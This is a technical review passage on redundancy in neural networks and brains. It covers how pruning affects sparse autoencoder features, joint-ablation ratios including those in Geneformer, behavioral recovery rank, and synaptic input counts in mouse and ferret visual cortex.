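Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning is likely to disturb frequent features because they depend on weights that many other features also use, while rare features depend on more specific weights that fewer features share. They did not test this, which would require identifying the weights each feature uses. Even if they are right, a rare feature could survive because pruning happened to spare the few weights that carry it or because many weights carry it.

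The pattern may also come from the autoencoders. When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random seeds, only 1.1% to 3.9% of the features matched, but they used a single seed to compare unpruned and pruned models. If this gave both autoencoders the same starting directions, rarely active features would have moved little from them during training and would match regardless of what pruning had done to the model. Some survival rates are suspiciously high. Magnitude pruning at 50% ruined the predictions of Llama 3.2 1B, yet more than three quarters of its rarest features appeared to survive. Training another autoencoder from the same seed on a model with random weights would be a useful control. If the rare features still matched, the shared starting point would explain the result.

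A feature can also fail the test without disappearing, because the second autoencoder may split it into several features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) allows for this by building a replacement from up to eight features of the second autoencoder. It also compares single features by removing a feature and then its match, and measuring how much the resulting changes in the network's output differ. If the match has an effect in the same direction but half as large, the relative squared error is 0.5² = 0.25, which is just small enough to pass.

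A feature that keeps its direction after pruning may not matter to the model. Borobia and colleagues removed single features from the unpruned models and measured the change in predictions by D, as Shilov and colleagues did. In Gemma 3 1B, the average D was 0.695 for the 100 features that best survived pruning and 0.696 for the 100 that survived worst. The two groups were almost as similar in the other models.

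But the method may have hidden real differences. To remove a feature, Borobia and colleagues replaced the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it without that feature. The reconstruction for Gemma 3 1B missed 36.7% of the variance. Much of the measured D may therefore come from this error, which is the same whichever feature they remove.

### When an autoencoder still works after pruning

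Researchers can avoid the problem of matching features by applying the original autoencoder to the pruned model. Gupte and colleagues worked out when this should succeed. If pruning changes a layer's weights by ΔW, the layer's output for a list of inputs x shifts by ΔW·x. The average squared length of this shift is the perturbation energy:

ε² = average of ‖ΔW·x‖² = Σ λᵢ‖ΔW·vᵢ‖²

The vᵢ are perpendicular directions in the space of inputs, and λᵢ is the average squared size of the inputs along vᵢ. Changing the weights therefore does more damage along directions where the inputs are large.

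Suppose a node has two inputs, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The variance is 1.9 in the direction where both inputs rise together and 0.1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. Lowering both weights by 0.5 gives ε² = 1.9 × (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.95. Lowering one weight by 0.5 and raising the other by 0.5 gives ε² = 0.1 × (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.05, because the second input largely replaces the first.

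Let E be the autoencoder's average squared error before pruning and E′ the error afterwards. Gupte and colleagues proved a bound that simplifies to

√E′ ≤ √E + (1 + L)ε

where L limits how strongly the autoencoder reacts to changes. If the layer's activity shifts by a distance of 1, the reconstruction shifts by at most L. In the worst case it moves in the opposite direction, which is why the two distances add up to 1 + L. With √E = 0.3, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, √E′ is at most 0.5. The formula covers the direct effect of pruning one layer and leaves out changes that arrive from earlier layers.

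Gupte and colleagues tested existing autoencoders on four language models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Magnitude pruning harmed the autoencoders most, while Wanda and SparseGPT, which account for the inputs, did much less damage. This agrees with the theory, but a low perturbation energy does not show why the removed weights were not needed. Removing an idle input adds almost nothing to ε², and neither does removing a duplicate if the other copy's weight rises to compensate.

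A small average error can also hide broken features. Gupte and colleagues point out that a reconstruction score of 0.99 is possible even if 5% of the features behave incorrectly. They therefore used three further tests:

- **Absorption:** whether a feature for words that begin with S still responds to them, or an unrelated feature has taken over some of these words.
- **Removing a spurious correlation:** whether deleting the features that link gender to profession still breaks that link in the pruned model.
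- **Selectivity:** whether deleting the features for one concept leaves other concepts intact.

Borobia and colleagues' results show why such tests are necessary. An existing autoencoder for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the unpruned model and only 2.4% after Wanda pruning removed half the weights. The autoencoder still worked well by that measure, but the pruned model's perplexity was 34,020.

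### Removing inputs together

Mozer and Smolensky could not distinguish redundant nodes from unused ones by removing one node at a time, since removing either kind does little harm. Removing two nodes together can distinguish them. If the two can substitute for each other, removing both does more harm than the two separate removals combined, whereas removing two unused nodes does no harm.

The table shows how this works for two inputs, A and B, when the correct output is 1. The ratio is the harm from removing both inputs divided by the sum of the harms from removing each alone.

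| Arrangement | Harm without A | Harm without B | Harm without both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each supplies 0.8, and the output cannot exceed 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Each supplies 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The output is 1 only if both are present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B copies A, and the output depends only on B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither has any effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

A ratio above 1 is evidence that the inputs are redundant. A ratio below 1 means that removing one input already does part of the damage that removing the other would do. This can happen when the output needs both inputs or when one passes its signal through the other.

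*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports a clear case of redundant nodes in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Removing nodes 12 and 19 together made the network misclassify more than half of the class 6 images it had classified correctly when either was removed alone. Similarly, in Shilov and colleagues' six-node community for "an", removing any one node did almost no harm, but removing a particular pair did a great deal.

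Removing carriers in pairs can reveal a node's safety margin only if the margin is small. If a node has 200 carriers and needs 50, it still works after losing any 150 of them, so each pair appears to contribute nothing. An experimenter would have to remove more than 150 carriers at once to find the limit.

### Pairs and triples in Geneformer

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed features together in a much larger network, Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on measurements of gene activity in about 100 million cells. Kendiukhov chose eight groups of three autoencoder features with related biological roles, such as cell division. For each of 200 cells, Kendiukhov removed the features in each group singly, in pairs and all three together, and measured the change in features of the last layer.

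The size of an effect was Cohen's d, the average change divided by a standard deviation. For three features A, B and C, the ratio was

R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

The average ratio was 0.59 for triples from the same biological pathway, compared with 0.74 for pairs. Kendiukhov credits the pair figure to a companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), although that paper states that it removed only single features. But the pairs within the eight triples gave similar ratios, from 0.72 to 0.78. Removing all three features had less effect than the sum of their separate effects in 94.1% of 5,000 measurements, and more in only 0.14%.

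Kendiukhov concluded that Geneformer is massively redundant and that the redundancy increases as more features are removed together. However, the ratios are below 1, which shows that the features' effects overlap. This is a different kind of redundancy from having more carriers than a node needs, which would produce ratios above 1.

Even the overlap may be an artifact of the measure. The companion paper says that Cohen's d uses a pooled standard deviation, but its procedure records only the variance of the change across cells. If the divisor is the standard deviation of that change, the ratio can fall below 1 even when the effects don't overlap. Suppose two features each lower a later feature by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and their effects are additive and independent. Each has a d of size 1. Together they lower the later feature by 2, with a standard deviation of √2, so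 the combined d is 2/√2 = 1.41 and the ratio is 1.41/2 = 0.71. For three such features, the ratio is √3/3 = 0.58.

These values are very close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59, even though the features in the calculation do not interact. If the divisor was instead the spread of the features' own activity, the calculation would not apply and the overlap would need another explanation.

Each triple contained one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11, so an earlier feature could act through a later one. When features form a chain like this, removing the first already removes part of the second's effect, as in the fourth row of the table above. Kendiukhov traced such a chain in the companion paper. Removing a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 weakened a similar feature in layer 5 (d = −3.84), and removing that one weakened a cell-division feature in layer 17 (d = −2.66). A better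 test for spare carriers would remove features from the same layer and compare the changes without dividing them by their standard deviation.

In the companion paper, Kendiukhov removed features one at a time and reached a nearly opposite conclusion. Of 52,116 significant effects on later features, 80.1% were reductions, which Kendiukhov took as a sign that features mostly carry necessary information. But that count excludes effects too small to be significant, including cases where other features fully made up for the loss.

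### Counting directions instead of weights

Matveev and colleagues measured redundancy without deleting anything. Their count of the directions a network needs, the behavioral recovery rank, starts from how strongly changing the weights affects the network's outputs. If θ* is the list of trained weights and δ a small change to it, the average squared change in the outputs, halved, is about

½ δᵀHδ

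H is a table of curvatures. Its eigenvectors vᵢ are directions of change, and its eigenvalues λᵢ show how sensitive the outputs are to each. Matveev and colleagues then started from a reference point θ₀ and restored the trained weights one direction at a time, beginning with the most sensitive:

θ_m = θ₀ + Σ [vᵢ·(θ* − θ₀)] vᵢ, summed over the first m directions

The reference point was a network with all weights at zero in the student network experiments and the untrained network in the handwritten digit experiments. The behavioral recovery rank is the smallest m that restores performance to a chosen level.

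Suppose a node has two inputs that always agree, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Raising both weights changes the output, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does not, so only one direction in weight space affects the output. Setting both weights to zero and then restoring only their component along that direction gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5, which produce the original output, so the rank is 1. But removing the second weight reduces the output by 30%. If that loss is too large, pruning without refitting has to keep both weights.

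If the second input were always zero, the rank would still be 1, but pruning could remove the second weight without changing the output. Comparing the rank with the number of weights that pruning must keep can therefore help distinguish copies from inputs that are always zero.

In the experiments with a ten-node teacher, this rank grew more slowly once the student was wider than the teacher, while the number of weights that pruning had to keep continued to grow. A fit with the turning point as a free parameter put it at 9.5 nodes, with a 90% interval of 8.6 to 11.3. When Matveev and colleagues ranked the directions by λᵢ[vᵢ·(θ* − θ₀)]², which also accounts for how far training moved the weights, about half as many directions were enough. All three pruning methods kept more weights than this number of directions at every width.

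The gap suggests that much of the redundancy is spread over combinations of weights, so that no single weight is dispensable. This fits the earlier result that recalculating the output weights stopped the growth when whole nodes were removed, which is expected if other nodes can jointly replace the missing ones. A count of directions cannot be used directly to shrink a network, though, because each direction has an entry for every weight in the network.

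The pattern was different for handwritten digits. Matveev and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 160 nodes each (26,506 to 152,970 weights and biases in total). The rank was a small fraction of these totals but grew roughly in proportion to them, while accuracy stayed between 95.3% and 97.1%. The wider networks therefore did more than add copies, which agrees with the growing core that Schoots and colleagues found. However, Matveev and colleagues trained only one network of each width, and their highest target was 92% accuracy, close to what a simple linear classifier achieves.

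The rank also depends on the required accuracy. With strict targets, the rank kept growing even in students much wider than the teacher, because many directions with small effects began to matter. Rescaling a ReLU's weights can also change the rank, even when the network still computes the same function.

### Counting inputs in the visual cortex

In brains, researchers can sometimes measure the inputs to a single cell directly. Chou, Wong and Guo (2025), in *Principles of visual cortex excitatory microcircuit organization*, tested 30,454 possible connections in the mouse visual cortex and found 1,790 excitatory ones. Their strengths followed a log-normal distribution, with most connections weak and a few very strong.

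Many inputs can still matter under such a distribution. If the natural logarithms of the strengths have a standard deviation of 1, the strongest fifth of the inputs supplies 56% of the total, but the effective count K is still 37% of the number of inputs. Under random pruning with rescaling, the total from 1,000 such inputs would fluctuate as much as the total from 368 equal ones. It also matters whether the strong inputs carry the same feature as the cell that receives them.

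Many cells in the mouse visual cortex respond to a particular pattern in a particular part of the visual field. *How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute to neuronal spike output* (2023) describes experiments that found the strongest connections between cells that responded to the most similar patterns. The experimenters proposed that a few strong inputs supply most of the excitation a cell needs to fire. This resembles the subset reading, with many weak connections contributing little to the cell's main function.

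The ferret results suggest the opposite. In *Cortical response selectivity derives from strength in numbers of synapses*, Scholl, Thomas and colleagues (2021) studied 155 synapses on five cells. They showed the animals moving stripes at different angles and recorded which synapses became active. They then measured the same synapses with an electron microscope, using size as an indicator of strength. Large synapses were no more likely than small ones to prefer the same angle as the cell.

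The cell's preference came largely from the number of active synapses. For example, if 30 synapses were active at the preferred angle and 15 at another, with the same mix of sizes, the total input would be twice as large at the preferred angle, even though the strong synapses had no special role. Scholl and colleagues found that more synapses were active near the preferred angle, while their average size did not change detectably. The result held for four of the five cells and for several definitions of an active synapse.

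In the ferret results, many inputs carry the feature, so k is large. But Scholl and colleagues did not remove any synapses, so they did not measure how many of those inputs the cell needs. A cell that responds only when at least 28 of its 30 matching inputs are active could lose only two of them and still respond.

The two sets of results may differ because the mouse experiments measured connections between neighboring cells, while the ferret synapses could also receive signals from distant ones. A connection between two cells can also consist of several synapses, so it may be strong even if each synapse is small. Scholl and colleagues add that rodents and carnivores may have differently organized circuits. Their sample contained too few small synapses, and although it was large enough to detect a correlation as strong as the one reported in mice, they could not rule out a weaker one.
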